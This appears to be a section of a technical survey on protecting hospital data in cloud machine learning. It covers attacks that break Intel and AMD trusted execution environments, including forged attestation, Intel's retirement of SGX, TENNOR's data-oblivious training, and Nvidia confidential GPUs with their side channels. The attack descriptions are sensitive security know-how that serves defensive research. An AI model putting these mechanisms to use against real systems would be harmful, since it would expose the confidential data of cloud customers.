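*Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack that breaks SEV-SNP without anyone opening the server. However, the attacker must control both the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, and the server must contain a device such as a graphics card. These requirements are modest for a cloud provider, and a server for masked offloading already contains a GPU that the provider controls.

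When an AMD server starts, a security processor on the chip fills in a table recording who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. The Mior attack leaves part of this table unset, which lets the hypervisor rewrite the protections. A team at ETH Zurich used it to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they made a malicious virtual machine's attestation reports describe a harmless one. Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory, which helps against the ciphertext attacks by Yuan and colleagues.

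The team tested only one chip, AMD's Zen 5 EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but could not change the BIOS on those machines.

| Attack | Access beyond the hypervisor | Products | What the attacker gains | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical | Intel and AMD TEEs, Nvidia's attestation | Keys, and unprotected GPU jobs that pass attestation | Intel: out of scope |
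| SKYFALL | None | AMD SEV-SNP | Register contents, including a disk key in a test | AMD: microcode and platform firmware |
| DDRop | One brief physical visit | Intel TDX and newer SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | On TDX, readable memory and forged attestation | Both vendors exclude physical attacks |
| Mior | BIOS and an attached device | AMD SEV-SNP, tested on Zen 5 | Readable and changeable memory, forged attestation | AMD: SEV firmware and platform firmware |

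AMD's first fixes for SKYFALL and Mior are dated 12 August 2026, three months before the attacks became public. The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware for SKYFALL in November and for Mior in December. Server makers then pass the update to their customers, so if the hospital rents a machine, it depends on the provider to install the update. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so the hospital can refuse a machine with an old one. This check may still be useful despite Mior, because the published forgery changed the record of the software, not the firmware version.

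However, updates have not ended this kind of attack. Some of the same researchers had corrupted the same table during start-up in two earlier attacks, RMPocalypse and Fabricked. Mior uses a separate flaw, and the fix for Fabricked did not stop it.

### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat models

A vendor's threat model defines which attackers its product is supposed to withstand. AMD's includes a malicious hypervisor and a modified BIOS, so Mior counts as a failure of the product, and AMD is repairing it. In its notice on TEE.fail, however, Intel kept its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD said it planned no fix for an earlier attack by people with access to the motherboard, because SEV-SNP's published threat model does not cover them.

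The vendors also leave many side channels to software developers. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* covers attacks in which a hypervisor watches a virtual machine through features for sharing the processor's cache and memory bandwidth. AMD considers these attacks out of scope and recommends algorithms whose running time does not depend on secrets. Intel responded similarly to *TDXRay*. Slalom, Goten and DarKnight left side-channel hardening to the chip's manufacturer, so their designers would have to do it themselves.

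The vendors have a reasonable case for not defending against every physical attack. Guaranteeing freshness for hundreds of gigabytes would use extra memory and reduce speed, and no mass-market server chip can resist every attacker with a laboratory. Large cloud companies guard their buildings, and a technician who wanted to read one customer's data would have to find the right server and reach it unobserved. For a hospital that trusts its provider as a company but worries about hackers or a careless administrator, a TEE that resists software attacks covers most of the risk.

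In this field's usual setup, though, the adversary is the cloud provider itself, which has physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues object to the vendors' position for this reason, since confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the provider. They list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and law-enforcement orders as ways an attacker could get access. Law-enforcement orders are a particular concern for a hospital that rents machines abroad, because the provider may have to comply. Attestation does not help, because it identifies the chip and the program but not the people who can open the server.

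The exclusion matters even more for a company that hides its model's weights on a customer's server. The customer has the machine permanently, can take as long as the attack needs, and has a motive if the model is valuable. TransLinkGuard and similar schemes are designed for this adversary. De Meulemeester and colleagues do not consider ordinary laptops and phones at risk from DDRop, so the concern applies to models on servers with the affected chips.

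Tramèr and Boneh's expectation has partly held for SGX. None of the four attacks breaks SGX through software alone, although SKYFALL and Mior break AMD's equivalent that way. SGX is not secure enough against the owner of the machine, and a firmware update is unlikely to change that because Intel does not consider it a defect.

### The end of SGX

Intel announced on 9 October 2026 that it will phase out SGX. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Diamond Rapids, Intel's next generation of server processors, will be the last to include it. Intel will concentrate on TDX and support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s. *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (Roach, 2026) reports that the new chips are due in 2027. Intel had previously stated on a support page that it had no plans to deprecate SGX on its Xeon Scalable processors.

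The attacks do not appear to be the reason for Intel's decision, since TDX is also vulnerable to TEE.fail and DDRop. According to Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The end of the SGX era"), one of Intel's main arguments for the decision was the spread of TDX among cloud providers, including Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. Antipov also writes that the main problem with SGX was the difficulty of adapting programs to it.

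Slalom, Goten and DarKnight are research prototypes for SGX. Replacing them is not urgent, because they are not in production use and SGX servers will remain available for years. But a company building a product on one of these designs now would have to plan for TDX or another TEE.

The masking would carry over because its mathematics does not depend on the type of TEE, and *SpliTEE* has already tested an adapted version of Slalom in a TDX virtual machine. Computation should not be much slower either, since TDX and the newer SGX had similar overheads on a single processor in tests by Chrapek and colleagues.

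The larger loss is that the hospital has to trust more code, because a TDX virtual machine adds a complete operating system to the few functions that masked offloading needs. Antipov warns that organisations that use SGX to verify specific pieces of software will have to rethink their architecture, and that Intel's transition guidance offers no universal automatic replacement for enclaves. TDX therefore weakens one of the best arguments for masked offloading, which is that it keeps the trusted part small.

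Intel's plans also reduce the need for masks, because data does not have to be hidden from a GPU that the TEE can trust. Intel is developing TDX Connect, which extends the protected environment to attached devices such as GPUs, and is working with Nvidia to coordinate the protections of their chips.

### What a broken TEE would mean for masked offloading

None of the four teams attacked a masked offloading system, but Slalom's guarantee to a remote client requires the TEE to act as a trusted third party. If the provider can read the TEE's memory, as with Mior or with DDRop on TDX, it can copy the scans after the TEE decrypts them and before the TEE masks them. The masks then do not protect the scans, and the provider does not need the seed.

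A narrower leak such as SKYFALL's would do the most damage if it exposed the mask seed. A system that ran entirely inside the TEE would have no mask seed, but the same leak could expose its keys.

An attacker who can change the TEE's memory can also defeat the correctness guarantee. Slalom's TEE compares two numbers to check the GPU's answer, and the attacker can alter the result after the comparison. Every one-time mask also depends on the TEE never using the same random numbers twice. A processor that cannot distinguish old data from current data cannot fully guarantee this, though nobody has tested whether such reuse would occur in practice.

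Forged attestation is the most damaging outcome, and the provider would not have to attack the hospital's TEE to achieve it. The hospital releases the key to its scans when it sees a valid signature and the expected hash. A provider with a stolen signing key, or with the forgeries that DDRop and Mior produce, could run an altered copy of Slalom that saves every scan to disk, and the hospital would send that copy the key. With a stolen signing key, the provider could also sign false reports for programs on any other computer until the manufacturer learned of the theft and revoked the key.

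Goten's three independent operators would not protect the training data against a forged attestation report, because each enclave holds all of it. An operator of either enclave who could forge a report would receive the complete training set from the hospital or the other enclave, without colluding with anyone. DarKnight's limit on colluding GPUs would not help either, because it covers only what the GPUs receive.

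Systems that use a TEE only to prove correctness face a different risk, which is forged evidence. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, the regulator relies solely on the TEE's signed evidence to check whether the company added the promised noise. If the company also owns the machine with the TEE, it has both a reason to forge that evidence and the physical access to try.

Otak, the inference system by Nawaz and colleagues that spreads its masks over three vendors' chips, is the only design here that accounts for a broken TEE. TEE.fail and DDRop weaken the case for using several vendors, because each attack works on both Intel and AMD hardware. The two vendors made the same trade-off in their memory encryption, so their failures are less independent than a multi-vendor design requires.

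These attacks do not affect protocols such as CryptGPU, which use no TEE. A hospital that keeps its whole neural network inside a TEE is as exposed as one that uses Slalom. The attacks therefore have little effect on the choice between masked offloading and a TEE alone, but they strengthen the case for cryptography, despite its higher overhead, when the provider itself is the adversary.

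## TENNOR: training that hides its memory accesses

Intel and AMD leave many side channels for software developers to handle. Developers can keep access patterns from revealing secret data by writing data-oblivious programs, which access the same addresses in the same order whatever the data are. This does not help against attacks such as DDRop or Mior, which expose the TEE's memory itself, but it removes the signal that Grover and colleagues used to identify encrypted digits. TENNOR, a training system from 2026, applies the idea to networks whose memory accesses depend heavily on the data.

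### Reading the whole table

Suppose a TEE holds a table with the entries 8, 3, 5 and 9 and needs the third. An ordinary program reads only the third address, so the machine's operator learns which entry it used. A data-oblivious program reads all four. It multiplies each entry by a flag that is 1 at the third position and 0 elsewhere, then adds the products: 0 × 8 + 0 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 0 × 9 = 5. Real programs usually replace the multiplication with a conditional move, a processor instruction that selects one of two values without a branch.

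The drawback is that a lookup now takes four reads instead of one, and would take 100,000 in a table with 100,000 entries. Oded Goldreich and Rafail Ostrovsky introduced oblivious RAM (ORAM), a general method that needs fewer reads. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the two basic ORAM designs.

Square-root ORAM would store a table of 100 entries with 10 dummy entries, encrypted and in a secret random order. It keeps the entries it has already read in a short list called the stash. For each lookup, the program scans the whole stash. If the entry is not there, the program reads it from the table; otherwise it reads an unused dummy. The operator therefore sees the program read one new, random-looking table position each time. After 10 lookups the dummies could run out, so the program has to reshuffle the whole table, which takes far longer than a lookup.

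Tree-based ORAM spreads this work out. It assigns each entry to a random leaf of a binary tree and stores it somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. A lookup reads the whole path, then reassigns the entry to a new random leaf. Lee and colleagues found that a tree-based ORAM made a language model's tokenizer, which turns text into numbered word fragments, about 19 times slower.

ORAM designs usually assume that nobody can watch the stash. In a TEE the operator may see accesses to the stash, so the program must handle it obliviously too. Researchers call this stronger property double obliviousness.

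Oblivious machine learning is older than masked offloading. In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016), Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues adapted several learning methods, including neural networks and decision trees, so that parties could pool their data in an SGX enclave without leaking it through memory access patterns.

### Why skipping neurons leaks

*TENNOR*, by Zifan Qu and colleagues, trains networks that do different multiplications for different inputs, unlike most networks in masked offloading papers. These networks have very wide output layers, with one neuron for each of tens or hundreds of thousands of labels. A hospital might use such a network to assign diagnosis codes to patient records. In the paper's largest test, the network sorts Wikipedia articles into 325,056 categories.

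Computing every output neuron for every record is wasteful, because only a few will have large outputs. An earlier system called SLIDE finds the likely ones with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar items in the same bucket. Each hash function compares the values at a few positions in a vector and returns the position of the largest. If the last hidden layer produces (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1) for a record, a function that compares positions 1 to 3 returns 2, and one that compares positions 1, 3 and 4 returns 3. Together they give the signature (2, 3), which identifies a bucket. SLIDE hashes the neurons' weights in the same way, so a record's bucket tends to contain the neurons that respond to it most strongly, and SLIDE computes and updates only those.

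Inside a TEE, the saving creates a leak. The operator cannot read the weights but can see which buckets the program opens. Because each output neuron stands for one label, anyone who worked out which neurons are in which buckets would get a shortlist of the network's likely diagnoses for each patient.

SLIDE also uses 50 hash tables, since a single bucket often misses relevant neurons. TENNOR uses one table and also opens neighbouring buckets. In the example, the second-largest value in the first group is at position 3, so (3, 3) is a neighbour of (2, 3). TENNOR allows the second- or third-largest value in place of the largest in up to three places of the signature, which gives 27 buckets per record with three hash functions and 131 with five. On four datasets, accuracy was close to that with 50 tables.

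### Turning the lookup around

An ORAM could hide these lookups one at a time. TENNOR handles a whole batch at once. It goes through all the buckets in order and gives each bucket's neurons to the records that need them, instead of looking up buckets for each record.

If record A needs buckets 2 and 4 and record B needs buckets 2 and 3, TENNOR visits buckets 1, 2, 3 and 4. At bucket 2 it copies the neurons to both records. At bucket 1 it performs the same reads and writes, but the conditional moves leave every record's data unchanged. The operator sees the same sequence of memory accesses whichever buckets the records need.

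Comparing every bucket with every request would take too long for a large batch, so TENNOR uses an oblivious hash table:

1. For each record, it writes a fixed number of requests, each naming one bucket, into a list of fixed length.
2. It sorts the requests into the bins of a hash table. The sorting method compares positions in an order that depends only on the length of the list, so the operator cannot tell where a request ends up.
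3. It goes through all the buckets. For each, it checks only the two bins that could hold matching requests. The bucket numbers and hash functions are public, so the choice of bins reveals nothing.
4. It sorts the requests back by record, then computes the outputs and gradients on the copied neurons.
5. Several records may have changed copies of the same neuron. It sorts the copies by bucket, adds up their gradients, updates the weights, and writes the result back with another walk through the buckets.

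Every bucket has room for 128 neurons, and dummies fill the empty places. If more than 128 neurons belong in a bucket, the extra ones wait in an overflow area and miss some updates. TENNOR periodically rehashes all neurons because their weights change during training, which gives the overflow neurons another chance at a place in a bucket.

### What the proof covers

The security proof compares the real list of memory accesses with one that a simulator produces from public settings alone, such as the batch size and the network's dimensions. If nobody can efficiently tell the two lists apart, the real one reveals nothing about the private values. Qu and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer and one wide output layer, assuming that the sorting, comparison and hash-table routines are secure and that the fixed-size bins never visibly overflow. The proof covers only an attacker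 who observes the computation without interfering with it.

TENNOR lists timing, power and rollback attacks as out of scope. It claims obliviousness for the algorithm but not for the compiled program. As a precaution, its basic routines are in assembly language, and compiler optimisation, which could have introduced branches, is turned off.

Attacks on other systems point to two gaps in TENNOR, though nobody has tested for either. The branch-free routines cover comparing, choosing, copying and sorting, but the output layer also needs the exponential function, whose code paths Spielman and colleagues exploited in SGX. If TENNOR calls a standard version, the same leak may remain. Also, when a conditional move keeps the old value, the ciphertext stays unchanged, as it does in the fix by Grover and colleagues, so an attacker who tapped the memory connection could see which requests matched.

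A limit that matters more for a hospital is that TENNOR treats the positions of non-zero inputs as public by default. The Wikipedia datasets represent each document by the words it contains, with one input position per word. If patient notes were represented this way, the operator could learn which words occur in each note, and these may well include the diagnosis. Qu and colleagues describe how to prevent this by processing every input position, whether or not it is zero. This added between 0.013% and 0.069% to the running time, so a hospital would have no reason to leave it out. The number of labels per record would still be visible.

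### Measured speed

The baseline runs SLIDE on Path ORAM, a tree-based design, inside the same TDX virtual machine. The table gives the time for one batch of 32 documents, with the speed-up in brackets. The last column is Qu and colleagues' estimate for one pass through the data.

| Dataset | Labels | ORAM baseline | TENNOR, 8 threads | TENNOR, 44 threads | One pass, 44 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
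| Wiki10-31K | 30,938 | 2.6 hours | 681 s (13.7×) | 248 s (37×) | 30.5 hours |
| Amazon-Sub | 92,814 | 16 hours | 2,086 s (27×) | 696 s (83×) | 257 hours |
| Wiki-325K | 325,056 | 208 hours | 4,718 s (157×) | 1,578 s (470×) | 24,364 hours |

The paper's headline result is that TENNOR cuts the time to train on one batch of 32 documents from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. At that speed, one pass through all 1.8 million training documents would still take nearly three years.

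The speed-ups are also hard to interpret. The baseline runs on one thread, because Path ORAM handles its accesses one after another, and uses 50 hash tables where TENNOR uses one. But it hides less than TENNOR, because SLIDE's own steps still depend on the data. With batches of 64, the speed-up fell to between 10 and 33 times, and Wiki-325K no longer fitted in the machine's 352 GB of memory. Qu and colleagues describe the times as averages over 1,280 documents, or 40 batches. At 208 hours per batch, the largest baseline test would have taken almost a year, so the 208-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

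TENNOR does not time an ordinary dense layer, which computes every neuron for every record. That is the more important comparison, because dense multiplication already accesses every weight in a fixed order and needs neither ORAM nor a hash table.

TENNOR's own timings can be used to estimate how long it would take to train the wide layer densely. To hide the non-zero positions for Wiki-325K, TENNOR ran every document through the full first layer, which has 1,617,899 × 128 weights, and computed that layer's gradients, which together took 1.08 seconds per batch. The wide layer has 325,056 × 128 weights, a fifth as many. Training it densely takes three such steps (the outputs, the gradients, and the error signals for the layer before), so at the same rate it would take about a third of a second. The exponentials and the weight update would add to this, but even if they made it ten times slower,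 a dense layer would need about 3 seconds where TENNOR needs 26 minutes. Without that tenfold allowance, the estimated gap is several thousand times for all three datasets.

The actual gap could differ a good deal from this estimate, but the reason for it is clear. TENNOR computes at most 16,768 neurons per record on Wiki-325K, about a nineteenth of the layer, but it reads the whole layer for every batch and spends most of its running time on oblivious sorting. Qu and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse training on CPUs matched or beat GPUs on wide layers, but those programs did not hide their memory accesses. At these sizes, hiding which neurons the program skips seems to take much longer than computing every neuron.

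### Which steps of masked offloading would need this

TENNOR does not use a GPU. A masked GPU could not easily take over its sparse lookups, because the GPU's operator would see which weights they access. Dense layers do not have this problem. With a dense layer for Wiki-325K, the TEE would send the GPU 128 masked numbers per document and unmask 325,056 results in a fixed order.

No published masked offloading system appears to have a TEE part that its designers made data-oblivious and tested, so nobody has measured the cost. Qu and colleagues list Slalom, Goten and AsymML among systems that protect models and inputs but do not address leakage through access patterns during training. The steps inside the TEE need different amounts of work:

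| Step in the TEE | Does the usual code depend on the data? | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and removing masks, checking results | No, it processes every number in order | None to the access pattern |
| ReLU and max pooling | Often, through branches | Compare, then a conditional move |
| Softmax, sigmoid and tanh | Yes, in many versions of the exponential function | An exponential with a single code path |
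| Finding the largest value to set the scale, as in Goten | Possibly, through branches | Compare, then a conditional move |
| Tokenizing text | Yes, through table lookups | ORAM or a full scan |

The changes in every row but the last are small. The tool by Grover and colleagues already automates the ReLU and max-pooling changes for networks that run entirely inside an enclave.

A language model's tokenizer looks up pieces of the prompt in two tables, and the *TDXRay* attack used these lookups to reconstruct prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals. Lee and colleagues, who include two of DarKnight's three designers, hide the lookups with a square-root ORAM. Because the tables never change, the TEE can keep several copies in different random orders and reshuffle one while using the others for lookups. It also tokenizes the next part of a long prompt while the GPU processes the previous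 one, so most of the extra work causes no delay.

In tests, the oblivious tokenizer ran in a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 that has its own TEE. For Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the first token arrived as quickly as with an unprotected tokenizer at typical prompt lengths. The operator can still see the prompt's length. This is the closest existing example of an oblivious TEE component working alongside a GPU, but that GPU computes on unmasked data. The same tokenizer should also work with a masked GPU, since the TEE would tokenize each part of the prompt before masking it.

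## Confidential GPUs as an alternative to masking

A hospital that can trust the GPU does not need to mask the data it sends there. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, were its first with their own TEE, and the newer Blackwell GPUs have one too. The whole network, including the non-linear layers, then runs on the GPU in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, while the CPU's TEE mostly loads data and issues commands.

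### How the GPU joins the TEE

A confidential GPU cannot work alone. The hospital first starts a confidential virtual machine on a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, and the provider assigns the GPU to it. Nvidia has published few details of what happens next and keeps much of the software closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 by intercepting the messages between the driver and the chip:

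1. The GPU starts up and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
2. Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine and a security processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic.
3. A firewall cuts the provider off from most of the GPU's memory and its control registers. In a scan of the register space, 7.94% of reads returned a value in ordinary mode and 0.02% in confidential mode.
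4. The GPU signs an attestation report with a key that depends on a secret burned into the chip. The virtual machine compares the firmware hashes in the report with reference values from Nvidia, and asks Nvidia's server whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
5. If everything matches, the virtual machine switches the GPU to its ready state.

The scans still have to cross the PCIe link, the standard connection between a processor and its graphics cards, which the provider can tap. The GPU also cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The driver therefore encrypts the scans and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, and the GPU copies it into its protected region and decrypts it there. Each channel numbers its messages, so the GPU rejects any that the provider resends. The hospital's program needs no changes.

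The scans and weights are readable inside the GPU. According to *CloakLM* (2026), Hopper and Blackwell chips restrict access to the memory but do not encrypt it, because encryption would slow every read of the weights. Chrapek and colleagues write that Blackwell adds memory encryption, but they could not test a Blackwell chip. Speed measurements on Blackwell are consistent with *CloakLM*'s account but do not prove it.

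Unencrypted GPU memory is less exposed than unencrypted server memory would be. The memory chips are in the same package as the GPU, so an attacker cannot clip a device onto the connection between them, which is the method used in TEE.fail and DDRop. Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the package, and Gu and colleagues note that doing so would probably destroy the chip.

### Inference on Blackwell

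Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured large matrix multiplications on a Blackwell B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. But transfers from the CPU to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second, and small transfers slowed even more.

Software that serves language models sends the GPU several small messages for every token, and confidential mode slows these messages. In one test with vLLM, a widely used serving program, the slowest type of message took 44 times as long as usual. These messages accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that confidential mode added. Normally vLLM overlaps such transfers with computation to hide the delay, but confidential mode forces them to run one after another. Yin and Wang turned off the overlap, which raised throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second, compared with 4,522 without protection.

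Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found the same pattern on B200 GPUs, where each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. Their patched version of SGLang, another serving program, moves the waiting to a separate thread. The patched result below comes from a much larger model than the unpatched one, so it overstates the effect of the patch. In another single-GPU test, however, the patch alone brought the time per token back to normal.

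| Measured by | GPUs | Task | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Qwen3.6-27B, default vLLM | 13–26% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, default SGLang | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | Mostly about 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% lower throughput |
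| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training a model with 41 billion parameters | 13% longer per step |

Both teams work for confidential-computing companies, but they also report unfavourable results, which makes their favourable ones easier to believe. Yin and Wang's main figures come from single runs. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites an overhead of 4 to 8% for the older H100. The overhead can grow as GPUs get faster, because the fixed delays then take up more of each step. With the same software, it was about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000, a smaller Blackwell card, and about 26% on the B300.

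### Training across several GPUs

Training on several GPUs adds traffic between them. In the most common method, distributed data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the network and processes different images. The GPUs then have to add up their gradients so that all copies receive the same update.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied the effect of encrypting this exchange. The GPUs form a ring and divide the gradients into as many pieces as there are GPUs. With four GPUs, each one passes pieces to its neighbour three times to add them up and three more times to distribute the totals. It encrypts every piece it sends and decrypts every piece it receives, which makes 12 cryptographic operations per exchange. The language model GPT-2 XL needs 142 exchanges per training step, so each GPU performs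 1,704 operations per step. ResNet-50 needs only five exchanges, or 60 operations.

Nvidia had not released a driver that supported this set-up, so Lee and colleagues emulated it by writing the encryption as ordinary GPU programs and running them on unprotected GPUs. The emulation came within 16% of a real H100 in confidential mode for ResNet-50, and within about 1% on average for the language models. But this comparison used a single GPU, so it could not cover the traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all of the slowdown.

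With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, 3.3 times as long for ResNet-50, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger bundles (400 MB instead of 44 MB) reduced the GPT-2 XL figure to 3.03. GPT-2 XL is close to a worst case, because each GPU had memory for only one training example at a time and spent little time computing between exchanges.

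The measured overhead is far lower on Blackwell, which encrypts NVLink (Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs). With eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that a training step in confidential mode took 13% longer for a dense model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a model of similar size that activates only some of its parts for each token. The dense model's overhead rose to 24% with 8-bit numbers, which reduced the computation but not the communication. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of the links between GPUs by 11 to 18%.

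The two studies are not directly comparable because Asad and Grunseid split each model across the GPUs instead of copying it. Still, the large factors in the 2025 emulation appear to come mostly from software encryption, so they should not be used to judge Blackwell. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 benchmarks on Blackwell hardware.

Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, according to Gu and colleagues, so the hospital has to assume that nobody taps the connections inside the server. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, but Yin and Wang point out that the provider runs the software that configures the switches between the GPUs, and the hospital cannot check that software through attestation. Training on a single GPU avoids both problems.

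### Comparison with masked offloading

| | Masked offloading | Confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Training speed | DarKnight: 24–41 times slower than plain GPUs | 11–24% longer per step on eight B200s |
| Largest network in the speed tests | Training: VGG16, 138 million parameters | Inference: 397 billion parameters on eight B200s |
| Non-linear layers | In the processor's TEE, with transfers around each linear layer | On the GPU |
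| Weights | Visible to the GPU in Slalom and DarKnight, hidden in Goten | Hidden from the provider |
| Wrong results | Slalom checks every linear layer | The GPU's isolation has to prevent them |
| Trusted parties | Processor maker; for Goten and DarKnight, also operators who do not collude | Processor maker, Nvidia, and the software in the virtual machine |

The speeds come from different networks and hardware, and DarKnight's tests used a small, old SGX processor. A newer one would narrow the gap, but the processor would still have to compute the non-linear layers and mask every input. Even in the pessimistic emulation, confidential mode slowed ResNet-50 by a factor of 3.3, while DarKnight without pipelining was about 52 times slower than three plain GPUs.

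Loading the scans takes a larger share of the running time for the hospital's image classifier than loading the input would for a language model. Lee and colleagues found that encrypting the images on the processor took 6 to 9% of the running time for two ResNets on two GPUs. Their encryption ran at less than half the speed Nvidia gives for its own, so the share would probably be smaller with Nvidia's. The hospital also avoids the quantisation that limited Goten's accuracy.

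### What the GPU's protections leave visible

Gu and colleagues examined six paths that data take between the virtual machine and the H100. On the main command path, the GPU and the driver encrypt each command's contents but leave metadata readable, such as which queue entry comes next. The provider can see when commands run, and it might reorder, repeat or skip some of them by changing the metadata. Other paths had smaller gaps. For example, large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing can reveal their size.

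Gu and colleagues did not recover any user data this way. They also could not examine the path that carries the training data and weights, which matters most to the hospital, because Nvidia's CUDA software is closed. They could only infer how that path should work. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the remaining details and hiding the timing differences.

Other researchers have found side channels between customers who share a server:

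- Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, used delays on NVLink to identify what another customer's GPUs were doing. On Google Cloud, the leak crossed from one virtual machine to another and revealed which 3D character the other customer was rendering.
- Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, attacked the GH200, a chip that joins a processor to a Hopper GPU. Their attacker had one hardware partition of the GPU and the victim another. By timing how long the system took to move memory pages, the attacker identified the victim's language model with about 90% accuracy and estimated the prompt's length to within 4.6 tokens on average.
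- Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, needed no shared GPU at all. Their attacker timed its own reads from the server's main memory, which slowed down while another GPU was writing there. The slow periods revealed the length of a language model's answers almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.99). For models that refuse briefly, they also showed whether the model had refused a request.

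The last attack requires the victim's model to write to main memory continuously. It failed against a production set-up that transferred data in bursts, and the full attack worked on only about two thirds of newly started victims. Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider their finding a security issue, because the leak is coarse. The leak is indeed coarse, but a prompt's length or a refusal can be sensitive in a medical setting.

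Song et al. and Nazaraliyev et al. ran their victims as ordinary processes or containers, not inside confidential virtual machines, so their results do not show that confidential mode leaks in the same way. But encryption alone would not hide how long a transfer takes. Nvidia disables some timing and profiling tools in confidential mode to limit such leaks. The clock that Song et al.'s attacker used still works there, however, since Asad and Grunseid used it for their measurements.

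Masked offloading has no advantage over confidential GPUs against these leaks. The GPU's operator receives new masked data for every token, so it can count the tokens directly. Neither approach prevents side-channel leaks from the processor. The tokenizer attack that Lee and colleagues (2026) defend against recovers prompts from the processor's memory accesses, whatever kind of GPU does the remaining computation. *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes side channels specific to language models inside TEEs as an open problem that nobody has studied systematically.

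### Whether masking still has a use

Advocates of masking point first to GPUs without a TEE. A company that ships a model to phones or to a hospital's own workstations cannot assume that they have an Nvidia server GPU, so confidential GPUs are not an alternative there. Zhou and colleagues studied disguised weights for this case. The earlier fast disguises they attacked gave little protection, and their own stronger one has been tested only against the attack they designed for the earlier ones. Masks that hide weights properly require as much work from the TEE as computing the layer itself. These devices do need another form of protection, but no published scheme clearly provides it at a useful speed.

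Belikov and Fedotov propose a scheme for data centres in which a few confidential GPUs offload part of their work to cheaper ordinary ones. Because the trusted hardware is a GPU, the non-linear layers are no longer a bottleneck, but data transfer is. A confidential GPU also encrypts everything it sends out of its protected memory, including data that masks already hide. At the B300's 12 GB per second, the 50 MB that Slalom transfers for one VGG16 image would take about 4 milliseconds.

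The other argument for masking is that it requires less trust. A one-time pad keeps the scans secret even if the GPU is hostile, faulty or fake. With a confidential GPU, the hospital has to trust Nvidia's closed firmware and driver. It also has to trust that the attestation report comes from a genuine protected GPU, and TEE.fail showed how to fake that report. A provider would gain nothing by substituting an unprotected GPU under Slalom, because Slalom already assumes the GPU is unprotected.

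Critics reply that masking protects against a compromised GPU, which is the stronger part of the system. Masking and confidential GPUs both depend on the processor's TEE, which most of the attacks of 2025 and 2026 targeted and broke. A provider that can read a TDX virtual machine's memory gets the scans with or without masks. Masking also reduces the amount of trusted code by less on TDX than it did on SGX. Its remaining advantage is independence from Nvidia, but it takes many times as long to run.

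The speed gap may widen. Intel's TDX Connect and a similar AMD technology are meant to let a GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly, without a staging buffer. Linux received the first parts of the necessary support in February 2026, but Gu and colleagues report that version 590 of Nvidia's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Direct access would not help a masked system much, because its bottleneck is the work inside the processor's TEE.
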